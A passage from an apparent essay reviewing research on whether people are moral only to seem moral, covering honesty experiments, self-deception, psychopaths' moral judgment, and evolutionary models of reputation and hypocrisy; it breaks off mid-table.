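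Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates averages like these. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* had already estimated that the overall effect might be as small as 0.18, or even zero. After correcting for this bias, Rotella and colleagues put the effect at 0.51 with an observer and at −0.01 without one. The data from unobserved participants were about nine times more likely if licensing did not occur than if it did.

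So a good deed seems to excuse a bad one mainly when other people are watching, as one would expect if its value lies in the reputation it earns. Someone who only wanted to feel moral could draw on the memory of a good deed just as well in private. However, this evidence comes from comparing different experiments. Rotella and colleagues think the lack of observers explains why many online studies failed to find licensing, but online studies differ from laboratory ones in other ways too.

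### Honesty that nobody can check

If people behaved morally only to appear moral, they should lie freely when nobody could catch them. In a task that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi introduced in 2013, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives money in proportion to the report. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied. But a fair die shows each number about equally often, so if a large group reports too many sixes, some of its members must be lying.

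Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies of this kind, some with dice and some with coins or draws from an urn, covering 44,390 people in 47 countries. They compared the studies on a scale where 0 means that a group earned what honest reporting would have earned it, and 1 means that everyone claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

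Suppose a die pays $1 for each dot. An honest group would earn an average of $3.50 per person, and a group of shameless liars would earn $6. A group that lied as much as the average in these studies would earn about $4.09. If a coin paid only for heads, the equivalent result would be about 23 per cent of those who flipped tails reporting heads. The larger studies modelled on Batson's coin flip implied a rate of about 40 per cent. But participants in those studies chose whether to flip, and people who are openly selfish or strictly honest may have been less likely to do so.

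The most that a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but an extra dollar hardly changed the average report. People who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times in some studies, lied less than those who reported once, so they did not become bolder as they learned that nothing happened to liars. People behaved much the same whether the money came from the experimenter, as in most of the studies, or from another participant, as in almost a dozen.

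People also seemed to care about appearances. Those who rolled dice reported fives more often than chance would predict, even though a six paid more. Some must have lied without claiming the highest payoff, perhaps because a five looks less suspicious than a six.

Abeler and colleagues tried to separate the wish to be honest from the wish to seem honest by modeling many possible motives mathematically. In one model, people want money and a reputation for honesty but don't mind lying. The actual die roll is irrelevant to such a person, because reporting a five brings her the same money and the same suspicion whether she rolled a two or a six. The model often predicts that everyone will give the same report, but that didn't happen in any of the studies.

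A model in which people simply dislike lying fits the pooled data but failed in new experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. When Abeler and colleagues raised the share of high-paying outcomes from 10 to 60 per cent, the proportion of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. Falsely claiming the high-paying outcome arouses less suspicion when that outcome is common, though it is just as much a lie. People also lied less when a computer recorded the true outcome, even though the experimenters used a double-blind procedure to reassure them that lying would have no consequences.

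Only two of the models passed all the tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest. The preference for being honest need not be moral integrity in Batson's sense. Abeler and colleagues note that a dislike of lying could come from moral or religious conviction, but also from concern for one's self-image or reluctance to defy the person asking.

Research on dishonesty has a poor record for reliability, with several retractions and allegations of fraud. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, analysed 286 statistical tests from 99 articles. He estimated that only 38 per cent of the significant results would hold up if someone repeated the studies exactly. Of the 61 articles that reported more than one test, 11 had results too consistent to be plausible.

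His criticism applies mostly to claims about what makes people cheat more or less. The estimate that people give up three-quarters of the possible gain is safer, because it compares average reports with known odds and doesn't depend on differences between groups. Publication bias could still affect it, since Bartoš cites an earlier meta-analysis that found signs of such bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour. One of the pooled studies is by Francesca Gino and a co-author, but its 304 participants are less than 1 per cent of the total.

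### How much can appearance explain?

Of every 100 people in the pooled dictator games, 45 take the larger payment even when they know that it hurts the recipient. Another 39 choose fairly even though they could have avoided finding out whether the recipient would be hurt. If we assume that hiding the payoffs makes nobody fairer, the remaining 16 are fair when they know the facts and selfish when they can avoid knowing them. As a rough estimate, concern for appearances alone could account for about 16 of the 55 fair choices people make when they know the payoffs, or three in ten.

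The true share could be lower, because some of the 16 were not paying attention and others may have thought they had no duty to look. It could also be higher, because some of the 39 may have clicked because leaving the button alone would have felt awkward, and then had no excuse left. The studies of private honesty limit how much higher it could be, because people in those studies passed up most of the available gain when nobody could have proved that they lied.

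In almost all of those studies, some people reported the outcome that paid least. A person who rolls a one and cares only about money and reputation has no reason to report it, because she could say she rolled a three and earn more without arousing suspicion.

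## Does a successful pretender have to deceive itself?

Someone who often acts selfishly when she has an excuse still needs other people to trust her. She could earn their trust as a *knowing pretender*, who understands moral standards but does not care about them and deliberately fakes commitment, like Glaucon's unjust man. Or she could be a *self-deceived pretender*, who sincerely believes that she is moral while her conduct serves her own interest. A knowing pretender may reveal that she is faking. Self-deception leaves her with less to reveal, but she may then act on false beliefs.

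### Why deceiving yourself might help

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Deception often benefits the deceiver, so selection favours individuals who can spot it. A liar who knows she is lying may show it, for instance by sounding nervous. As observers get better at noticing such signs, liars who don't know they are lying gain an advantage. Trivers concluded that it is naive to expect natural selection always to favour a more accurate picture of the world.

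von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two further benefits. Conscious lying takes mental effort, because the liar has to remember the truth while telling a different story. And if the deception comes to light, people may punish a self-deceiver less.

Suppose a manager gives a job to a friend. If she knows she is favouring him, she has to hide it from her colleagues, who will be furious if they find out, and keep her invented reasons consistent. If she has convinced herself that he was the best candidate, she can say so. Colleagues who later see the other applications may think she was biased, but are less likely to think she was corrupt.

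Von Hippel and Trivers also argue that self-deception lets people display more confidence than they should have, which brings social advantages. Most experiments on their theory have tested this part.

### Can one person be both liar and dupe?

Self-deception sounds impossible if it means lying to yourself, because the same person would have to both know the truth and not know it. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that mental processes can be cut off from one another. For example, a person may have an unconscious memory or attitude that conflicts with her conscious one. She may also avoid learning the truth in the first place. If the manager stops reading a rival's application as soon as she finds a weakness in it, she never discovers that the rival was better.

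The psychologist Robert Kurzban goes further in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). He thinks the mind consists of many specialised systems, or *modules*, which share only some of their information. In a visual illusion, for example, someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal can still see one as longer, because the knowledge doesn't change what the visual system produces.

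Kurzban compares the part of the mind that explains our conduct to others with a government's press secretary (the economist Robin Hanson uses the same comparison). A press secretary's job is to make the government look good, which can be easier if nobody tells him about the scandals. Similarly, the system that produces the manager's explanations may contain only the flattering version of events, while other systems steer the job towards her friend.

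Research on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two halves, shows how this might work. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snowy scene while his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw. With his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, he picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave a sensible explanation without access to the real reason, and he apparently believed it. But his brain was unusual, so the experiment doesn't show that healthy people hide selfish motives from themselves, or that selection favoured doing so.

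In a 2011 reply to von Hippel and Trivers, Kurzban objected that the term "self-deception" assumes a single self that both deceives and is deceived. If he is right, some of the manager's mental systems contain false information that is useful for persuading other people, but no part of her deceives another. There may then be no single answer to whether she *really* believes that she was fair, and the difference between a knowing and a self-deceived pretender depends on which parts of the mind contain the accurate information.

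The account also suggests a way to limit the harm from false beliefs. If only the part of the mind that produces speech uses the flattering version, the rest can still make decisions with accurate information, so the false belief should not lead people into bad bets or bad investments.

### People who expect to persuade others

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they can gain from persuading others. In Munich, 288 participants took a short intelligence test in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in brief face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The other half knew nothing about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group, and was paid for accuracy.

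Since two people in every group of four must be in the top two, the average estimate should be 50 per cent. Those who did not know about the interviews averaged 57.8 per cent, and those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0. That difference stops being statistically significant if one very pessimistic participant is left out, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8 per cent against 54.4.

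The experimenters also tested whether confidence helps contestants persuade employers. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball that usually, but not always, indicated whether they had done well, so luck made some contestants more or less confident. In the interview they could say only one sentence, which stated their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. This effect fell only to 0.29 points when the analysis accounted for the number the contestant announced, so how they said it seems to have mattered too.

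Together, these two results imply a small advantage. Expecting an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points in the first experiment and 6.4 in the second. If each point of confidence raises an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, the estimate would rise by roughly 1.3 to 2 points out of 100. That could still matter over a lifetime of such encounters, but it would do little to disguise anyone.

Trivers's explanation depends on signs that liars give off in person, so persuasion in writing is a useful comparison. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expect to persuade others overestimate their performance, seek feedback in ways that tend to bring good news, and become more persuasive as a result. Their participants persuaded others in writing, where nobody could see a nervous face, so confidence must have helped in some other way, perhaps by leading people to make stronger claims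 or write more convincingly. Confidence rose less than in the Munich experiment, which fits the idea that people deceive themselves more when others can watch them, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Before and after each debate, the researchers asked the debaters about relevant facts, which side would win the same debate in other rooms, and how to divide money between two charities, one of them linked to the motion. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions.

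Before debaters were assigned sides, the two groups held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points in how likely they thought the facts were to favour the motion, and by 6 points in how likely they thought their side was to win elsewhere. Their beliefs did not converge during the debates, which lasted about an hour, even though debaters learned more arguments for the other side.

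The table shows how much the goal of persuading others shifted people's answers in these studies. The shifts are in standard deviations so that different kinds of answer can be compared.

| Study | Participants | What shifted | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, both experiments | 688 | Confidence in own test result | 0.31 |
| Soldà and colleagues | 600 | Estimate of own correct answers | 0.11 |
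| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 | Beliefs about facts | 0.26 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 | Confidence in the assigned side | 0.23 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | 473 | Donations to charities | 0.05 |

Donations come closest to a moral commitment, and they shifted least. The debaters changed their beliefs about the world more readily. Before the debates, the gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance, but afterwards it was larger and statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that debaters in the online tournaments rushed the donation question because it came last and was the most complicated.

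It is also unclear whether believing their own side helped the debaters. The judges gave slightly better scores to those who had agreed with their side before the tournament, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.10). Self-persuasion may be a by-product of preparing a speech. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. People who think of mostly favourable arguments and then forget that they weren't looking for unfavourable ones will end up deceived, whether or not selection favoured self-deception.

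Experienced debaters were no less prone to overrate their side's chances, but their beliefs about the facts were less distorted. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of experience and 10 among the rest. So people may learn to argue well without believing everything they argue for, which is what a knowing pretender needs to do.

### Does it work for moral beliefs?

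These experiments measured self-deception about results on an intelligence test, which someone can check. Moral self-deception might be easier, because people can keep a flattering view of their own character by changing what they count as fair. Or it might be harder, if people care more about being honest with themselves on moral questions.

Two older experiments in Schwardmann and colleagues' review concern something closer to moral belief. In one, by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of participants negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who knew which side they were on before reading the evidence came to see the outcome that suited them as the fair one, so they disagreed more about what settlement would be fair than those who learned their side afterwards. The difference was about one standard deviation in the original study and 0.65 in a replication.

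In a study by Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche, 99 participants gave financial advice. Those offered a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. An adviser who has convinced herself that the asset is good can recommend it with a clear conscience.

The advisers' investments also bear on Kurzban's idea that flattering beliefs stay in the part of the mind that talks to others. If the mind does separate speaking from deciding, the separation is incomplete, because the advisers' beliefs affected how they invested their own money. The debaters' beliefs also affected their own decisions, since they could win a prize for accurate answers. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that a neutral judge answering the same questions had a 69 per cent chance of winning, against about 65 per cent for a debater. Raising the prize from €5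 to €50 made no clear difference to how much debaters deceived themselves, although at the higher prize their false beliefs cost them about €2 per question.

Such mistakes could harm a pretender much more than losing €2 would. Someone who doesn't realise that she treats her colleagues unfairly may not notice that they are about to complain. She may also cheat when people are watching, because she doesn't think of it as cheating, while a knowing pretender would wait until she was alone.

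### How much is there to hide?

Hiding the signs of lying is only worthwhile if other people can read them. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying. People with no special aids or training were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 47 per cent of lies but also mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies.

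Those figures limit how much self-deception can help in a single encounter. If a self-deceived speaker looks exactly like someone telling the truth, observers would disbelieve her 39 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a conscious liar. Self-deception would therefore protect her from disbelief in about 8 of every 100 lies. If most lies already pass unnoticed, a conscious liar runs little risk of her face giving her away.

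Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory studies may understate how well people detect lies in everyday dealings with spouses, recruiters and loan officers. A wife who has known her husband for 20 years has more evidence to judge him by than a student watching a stranger on video. In some of their sessions, employers took a three-minute lesson in spotting liars before the interviews. Contestants' confidence then no longer seemed to persuade them, but an accident in how the coloured balls fell makes this result hard to interpret. Even taken at face value, the result fits poorly with Trivers's theory, which implies that sincere confidence should help more when observers are better at spotting fakes.

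People also discover lies in ways that have nothing to do with the liar's manner. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often well after the lie, and fewer than 2 per cent had relied only on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. Evidence such as an email can still expose someone who sincerely believes her own false claim. Her sincerity might help her afterwards, if people forgive self-deception more readily than deliberate deceit. So of the three benefits that von Hippel and Trivers describe, milder punishment may matter more for a long-term reputation than hiding nervousness does.

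But observers can also learn to discount sincerity. Once people expect a salesman to believe in whatever he is selling, they learn little about the product from his belief in it. Experienced judges at the debating competitions predicted that debaters would come to believe their own side, and slightly overestimated how much they would.

### Knowing what is right without caring

A pretender who doesn't deceive herself still has to understand morality without being moved by it. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt this is possible, because they think moral judgment depends on feelings such as sympathy and guilt. One test comes from research on psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, lack of guilt, manipulation of others and impulsive, often criminal behaviour.

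James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, reported that psychopaths lack a piece of moral knowledge that even young children have, the difference between moral rules and conventions. Children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Blair gave a similar task to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths drew much less of a distinction. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, saying that these would be wrong even if the authorities allowed them.

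Blair suggested that the offenders may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules. People whose release may depend on seeming reformed have good reason to condemn every act they are asked about. If so, they failed the test because they were trying to look moral, and their answers are weak evidence of what they understood.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to prevent prisoners from making a good impression by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick out which. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but his IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did.

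Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) stated a stronger conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people. Some dilemmas involved harming one person by direct physical contact to save others, and some involved harming the person at a distance. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgments, rating the direct harms less permissible.

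Other researchers have found differences between the moral judgments of psychopaths and those of other people. In *Utilitarian Moral Judgment in Psychopathy* (2012), Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared 24 psychopathic prisoners with 24 non-psychopathic prisoners and found that the psychopaths approved more readily of harm at a distance. Those with low anxiety also approved more readily of direct harm when it would save more people. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, found that psychopathy correlated only weakly with moral judgment (0.1 to 0.2).

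Cima's sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a difference of that size. Its dilemmas also tested only whether psychopaths know right from wrong. Cima and colleagues inferred from psychopaths' behavior that they don't care, but people can behave badly for other reasons, such as poor self-control. Still, the later findings are closer to their view than to Blair's. Psychopaths' moral judgments seem to differ from other people's much less than their conduct does, so a person can understand morality fairly normally and care very little about it.

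This shows that a knowing pretender is possible, but not that she would succeed. Most of the psychopaths in these studies were in prison or secure hospitals, so they had failed to keep a good reputation. Many are also impulsive, whereas a skilled pretender has to give up small gains now to keep people's trust. A patient person who didn't care about morality would be a better example, but researchers would have trouble finding one who pretended well.

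### Why knowing pretenders might stay rare

Linda Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, argued that selection could keep a small number of sociopaths, by which she meant people who manipulate others without remorse, in a population indefinitely. She cited estimates that they make up 3 to 4 per cent of men and less than 1 per cent of women. She attributed their persistence to *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is.

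When cheats are rare, most people they meet trust them without checking. As cheats become more common, they meet one another more often and find fewer people to exploit, and everyone else becomes warier. At some level, cheats do no better than honest people, and their share of the population stops growing. If their share falls below that level, people become less wary and cheats again do better than honest people.

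Mealey distinguished two routes to this result. She thought some people have a genetic disposition that makes them indifferent to others in almost any environment. She thought others learn to cheat when they have little to gain from cooperating, so the number of these learned cheaters rises and falls with social conditions.

The low number of sociopaths fits her theory, but it also fits the view that psychopathy is a disorder that selection has not removed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether cheats do about as well as honest people when cheats are rare, and worse when they become common, which prison statistics can't show.

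The limit she describes also applies to self-deceived pretenders. A partner who loses money to a cheat loses just as much if the cheat meant well. If such people became common, others would grow wary of sincere promises as well as insincere ones. But self-deception may also limit how badly they behave. The manager who needs to believe that she was fair can choose her friend over a slightly better candidate, but she would struggle to believe it if her friend were plainly unqualified. A knowing pretender is limited only by the risk of getting caught.

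### What the audience approves of

Both kinds of pretender need to know what other people will approve of, which is not always what is right. In a slave-owning society, a person who recognised that slavery was wrong would have gained little admiration from her neighbours for saying so, and might have lost a good deal. She would have competed better for their good opinion by knowing exactly how they expected a respectable slave-owner to behave.

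Seeking approval and doing good can also require different actions when the audience lacks information. Donors may admire a charity that spends almost nothing on administration, even if a less frugal one saves more lives. A director who wants their approval therefore has reason to cut the accounts department, even if expanding it would save more lives. And when an agent deals with several audiences that disagree, the same action may win approval from one and lose it with another, although the facts have not changed.

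The psychopathy experiments rarely distinguish people who think an act is wrong from people who just know that most others think so. A prisoner of either kind would score well by picking out the acts that Aharoni's team counted as moral wrongs.

Predicting what others will approve of still takes more than memorising rules, because people often face cases that no rule covers and their audience will ask for reasons. A pretender who understands why people object to broken promises can work out which excuses they will accept, so selection for a good reputation could produce agents who reason about morality very well. Some might notice where their audience is mistaken, though this will be difficult for a self-deceived pretender, because she benefits from sharing her neighbours' beliefs. A knowing pretender can see the mistake, but has no reason to mention it unless it would make her look good.

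## When does selection favour honesty that nobody sees?

A pretender helps when others are watching and refuses when she thinks she can get away with it. Whether she does better than someone who helps in both cases depends on how often her refusals are discovered and how much she loses when they are. The fourth premise of the case for pessimism is that she does better. Biologists have built models in which that premise is true under some conditions and false under others.

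Ohtsuki and colleagues address the question most directly, because their model mixes public and private acts. The population is so large that no two agents ever meet twice, so nobody can return a favour to the person who did it. In each round, agents pair up at random, and the donor either pays *c* to give the recipient *b* or refuses. A share *p* of these interactions is public, and everyone learns what the donor did. The rest are private and become known with probability *q*. The chance that any given act becomes known is therefore

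*Q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If half of all interactions are public and one private act in five comes out, *Q* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6.

Every agent has a good or bad name, and everyone agrees on who has which. If a donor's act becomes known, she gets a new name based on that act alone; otherwise she keeps her old one. A donor can face four situations, since the act may be public or private and the recipient's name may be good or bad. She can help or refuse in each, which makes 16 possible strategies. The three that matter most here are honesty, hypocrisy and universal refusal. An honest donor helps only recipients with good names, whether or not the act is public. A hypocritical donor also helps only those recipients, but only in public. A donor who follows universal refusal never helps anyone.

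### What a private refusal costs

Suppose that everyone is honest, and a donor with a good name meets a deserving recipient in private. If she helps, she pays *c* and keeps her good name. If she refuses, she saves *c*, but with probability *q* others find out and she gets a bad name. Donors then refuse to help her, which costs her *b* per round. To clear her name she has to help a deserving person and have others learn of it. Since others learn of her acts with probability *Q* in each round, she waits 1/*Q* rounds on average. A private refusal therefore costs her

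*q* × *b* × 1/*Q* = *qb*/*Q*.

Honesty is stable when this cost is greater than the saving *c*, or in other words when *b*/*c* is greater than *Q*/*q*.

Similar reasoning shows when hypocrisy is stable. A good name brings less benefit among hypocrites, because they help one another only in public, a share *p* of the time. A hypocrite who refuses a deserving person in public always gets a bad name, and loses *pb*/*Q* as a result. Hypocrisy is stable when this loss exceeds *c*, which means *b*/*c* is greater than *Q*/*p*.

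Universal refusal is always stable. A good name is worthless where nobody helps anyone, so a lone helper pays *c* and gets nothing back.

Suppose *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.5. If one private refusal in ten becomes known, *Q* is 0.55 and the hypocrite loses 0.1 × 5/0.55, or 0.91, per refusal. Each refusal saves her 1, so she does better than an honest agent. If one in five becomes known, *Q* is 0.6 and she loses 1.67 per refusal, so honest agents do better. The threshold is *q* = 0.11, so a hypocrite who kept 85 per cent of her private refusals secret would still do worse than the honest agents around her.

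Hypocrisy is also stable at both of these values of *q*, because *Q*/*p* is only 1.1 in one case and 1.2 in the other. When *q* is 0.2, neither honest agents nor hypocrites can invade a population of the other. This is because a donor who gets a bad name for a private refusal loses all the help she would have received if she lives among honest agents, but only the public half if she lives among hypocrites.

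| Chance that a private act becomes known (*q*) | Cost of a private refusal among honest agents | Cost of a private refusal among hypocrites | What is stable, besides universal refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.45 | Hypocrisy |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.83 | Honesty and hypocrisy |
| 0.3 | 2.31 | 1.15 | Honesty |

The table covers the case where people condemn private refusals they hear about. In that case hypocrisy stops being stable once *q* passes 0.25, because individuals then do better by helping in private, even among hypocrites. If people ignore what they hear about private conduct, hypocrisy stays stable however much they hear.

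Where several strategies are stable, Ohtsuki and colleagues mostly report the most cooperative one, arguing that competition between groups, or agents moving to better groups, would favour it. In this example, each act of help creates a net gain of 4 and hypocrites help only half the time, so an honest group earns twice as much as a hypocritical one. This is a plausible reason to expect honesty where groups compete or people can move between them. But within a single population of hypocrites, a few honest newcomers would earn less than the hypocrites, so honesty has to become common some other way before selection can maintain it.

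### Which social norms support honesty?

Whether an act earns a good or bad reputation depends on the population's social norm. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 256 norms that depend on what the donor did, whether the act was public, and whether the recipient had a good reputation. They found 9 that can make honesty stable and 48 that can make hypocrisy stable.

The difference comes from how people judge private acts. Honesty requires a norm that approves of helping deserving people and condemns refusing them, in private as well as in public. The norm must also never give donors a better reputation for helping people with bad reputations than for refusing them. People can meet this second requirement by approving of a donor whether she helps someone with a bad reputation or refuses (*simple standing*), approving only if she refuses (*stern judging*), or condemning her either way (*shunning*).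 Any of these three options for public acts can be combined with any of the three for private acts, which gives nine norms. Hypocrisy requires only that the judgment of public acts meet these requirements. Each of the three public options can then be combined with any of the 16 ways of judging private acts, which gives 48 norms.

The simplest norm, which approves of all help and condemns all refusals, is not among the nine. Under it, a donor gets a good name for helping someone with a bad name, and a bad name for refusing. If a good name is worth more than *c*, she should help such people too, at least in public. If it is worth less, she should help nobody. The honest strategy is not her best choice in either case.

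We can't infer how common honesty is likely to be from the numbers 9 and 48, because real societies don't choose norms at random. The numbers do show that hypocrisy survives under a wider range of norms. A society that judges people only by their public conduct can't sustain honesty, even if everyone eventually learns what everyone else does in private.

### Why more public life can weaken private honesty

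In this model, private acts must become known more often for selection to favour honesty in private when more interactions are public, though one might expect the opposite. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, they must become known about 2 per cent of the time when a tenth of interactions are public, 11 per cent when half are, and 18 per cent when nine-tenths are.

A hypocrite who is found to have refused someone help in private can soon repair her reputation by helping someone else in front of witnesses. But if most of her life is private, she may wait a long time for an act that others hear about, and until then people refuse to help her.

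Ohtsuki and colleagues predict from this that people should help least in private when private acts rarely become known and most interactions are public. They call for an experiment that mixes public and private interactions to test this prediction. They cite Engelmann and Fischbacher, who found that donors helped substantially more when others could see their scores. This confirms that visibility matters, but it doesn't show that frequent public acts make people less helpful in private.

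The prediction depends on the assumption that one good deed fully restores a reputation. An employer who learns that an accountant stole from a client will still remember the theft after the accountant holds a door open for someone. If a bad reputation outlasts several good deeds, private refusals do more harm to the person who refuses than they do in the model, and hypocrisy is harder to sustain.

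In some populations, neither strategy is stable. If help is worth only 1.5 times its cost, and *p* and *q* are both 0.3, then *Q* is 0.51 and both *Q*/*p* and *Q*/*q* are 1.7. Universal refusal is then the only stable strategy, because reputation brings too little benefit to offset the cost of helping in public, and private refusals are discovered too rarely to deter anyone.

### How long a bad name lasts

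In another model, cheating must be discovered more often than this for honesty to remain stable. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, studied agents who follow one of eight successful reputation-based strategies but sometimes cheat by refusing help they should give. A population of honest agents resists small increases in cheating only if *b* times the chance of discovery exceeds *c*. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, others must discover more than 20 per cent of cheating, compared with 11 per cent in the example above.

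The models differ in how long a bad reputation lasts. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta assume that people judge a donor in every round, and that if she cheats and nobody discovers it, they judge her as if she had followed the rule. A donor caught cheating in one round can therefore have a good reputation again after the next, even if she cheats again, as long as nobody discovers it. She loses one round of help, worth *b*, each time she is discovered, so the average loss from cheating is *qb*.

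In the model by Ohtsuki and colleagues, an act that nobody sees leaves a player's reputation unchanged. Privacy can therefore hide a refusal, but it also prolongs a bad name by hiding later good deeds. If half of all interactions are public and 15 per cent of private acts become known, a bad name lasts 1.74 rounds on average. A private refusal then loses the player 1.30 in later payoffs, and honesty survives. If a bad name lasted only one round, the loss would be 0.75 and honesty would fail.

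Which assumption is more realistic depends on the setting. A trader on a website with a permanent record of complaints is in the same position as the agents in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, or a worse one. A market stallholder whose customers assume the best unless they have just heard otherwise is closer to the agents in Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also found that cheating is harder to reverse than to prevent. If everyone already cheats half the time, a discovery rate of just over 20 per cent no longer makes it worthwhile to cheat less. By their formulas, the rate would have to reach 33 to 45 per cent, depending on the strategy. This is because people with a good reputation receive less help when even those who approve of them often refuse it. Honesty could therefore collapse after a temporary drop in detection and fail to recover when detection returned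 to its old level.

The Yámana of Patagonia are a human example. They normally shared food even with non-relatives, and someone who failed to share got a bad name and could lose their place in later sharing. But ethnographic reports describe people cheating when they were unlikely to get caught, for instance when they had taken prey that was easy to hide. Food sharing persisted despite this, which is consistent with most acts being visible and cheating being limited to those that weren't.

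A heavier penalty can help make up for a low risk of being caught cheating. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) compares norms under which people only withhold help with norms under which they also give up some of their own payoff to punish. When others often fail to notice refusals to help, the norms with costly punishment are the most efficient of the stable ones under a broad range of conditions.

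### How hypocrisy can help others cooperate

The hypocrites in these models hide what they do but don't lie about it. Lying changes what others learn from them, and in some models this helps sustain cooperation.

*The Social Maintenance of Cooperation through Hypocrisy* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2013) models a public goods game, in which players can donate to a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares among all players, whether or not they donated. Selfish players earn more because they receive a share without donating. If people copy whoever earns most, selfishness should spread until nobody donates. But people often can't see what a successful person did and have to rely on what he says. If a selfish player claims that he donated, those who copy him will donate.

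In the model, a fraction *h* of players are hypocrites who always claim to cooperate. The share of players who cooperate settles at *h*/(2 − *h*). With no hypocrites, nobody cooperates. A third of players cooperate if half are hypocrites, and 60 per cent cooperate if three-quarters are.

The false claims work by misleading other selfish players. Cooperators turn selfish when they meet a richer player who truthfully says he was selfish. Selfish players start to cooperate when they meet an equally rich player who falsely claims to have cooperated. (The formula follows if they copy such a player half the time.) At equilibrium, equal numbers of players switch in each direction.

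Bodnar and Salathé tested the prediction online with 414 adults in groups of up to 12, who played ten rounds. The players chose between strategies labelled only A and B, and after each round they saw another player's choice and earnings. The experimenters falsely displayed some selfish choices as cooperative, at rates from 0 to 75 per cent. By the tenth round, cooperation was close to the predicted level at each rate.

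The participants did not know that they were playing a public goods game, and the experimenters did all the lying. The experiment therefore shows how people copy success when they have false information about its cause. It doesn't show that people would keep believing others who had a reason to lie. Bodnar and Salathé also don't explain where hypocrites come from, since they fix the number of hypocrites in the model in advance.

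The argument for pessimism rests on the assumption that agents who do better become more common. In this model, selfish players always do better, but imitators copy the conduct that selfish players claim, so the success of selfish players spreads cooperation. This effect depends on imitation, because a child who genetically inherited a hypocrite's actual behaviour would be selfish too, whatever her parent had claimed.

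Hypocrisy can also help cooperation by putting pressure on others. *On the role of hypocrisy in escaping the tragedy of the commons* (Korman and Vacus, 2021) uses the example of recycling. A man whose neighbours all recycle may recycle too, to avoid their disapproval, but if hardly anyone recycles, he feels no pressure to start. In the paper's model, a hypocrite does just enough to look cooperative. To keep up the act, he criticises neighbours who don't cooperate, so he puts as much pressure on them as a real cooperator would.

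In the model, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1, and cooperators face no disapproval. In the worked example, a hypocrite loses 0.2 by keeping up appearances. Each neighbour who cooperates, or pretends to, lowers a hypocrite's payoff by 0.25 and an open defector's by 0.5. The table shows how much a player with four neighbours loses from each choice.

| Neighbours who cooperate or pretend to | Open defection | Hypocrisy | Cooperation | Cheapest choice |
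|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | Open defection |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | Hypocrisy |
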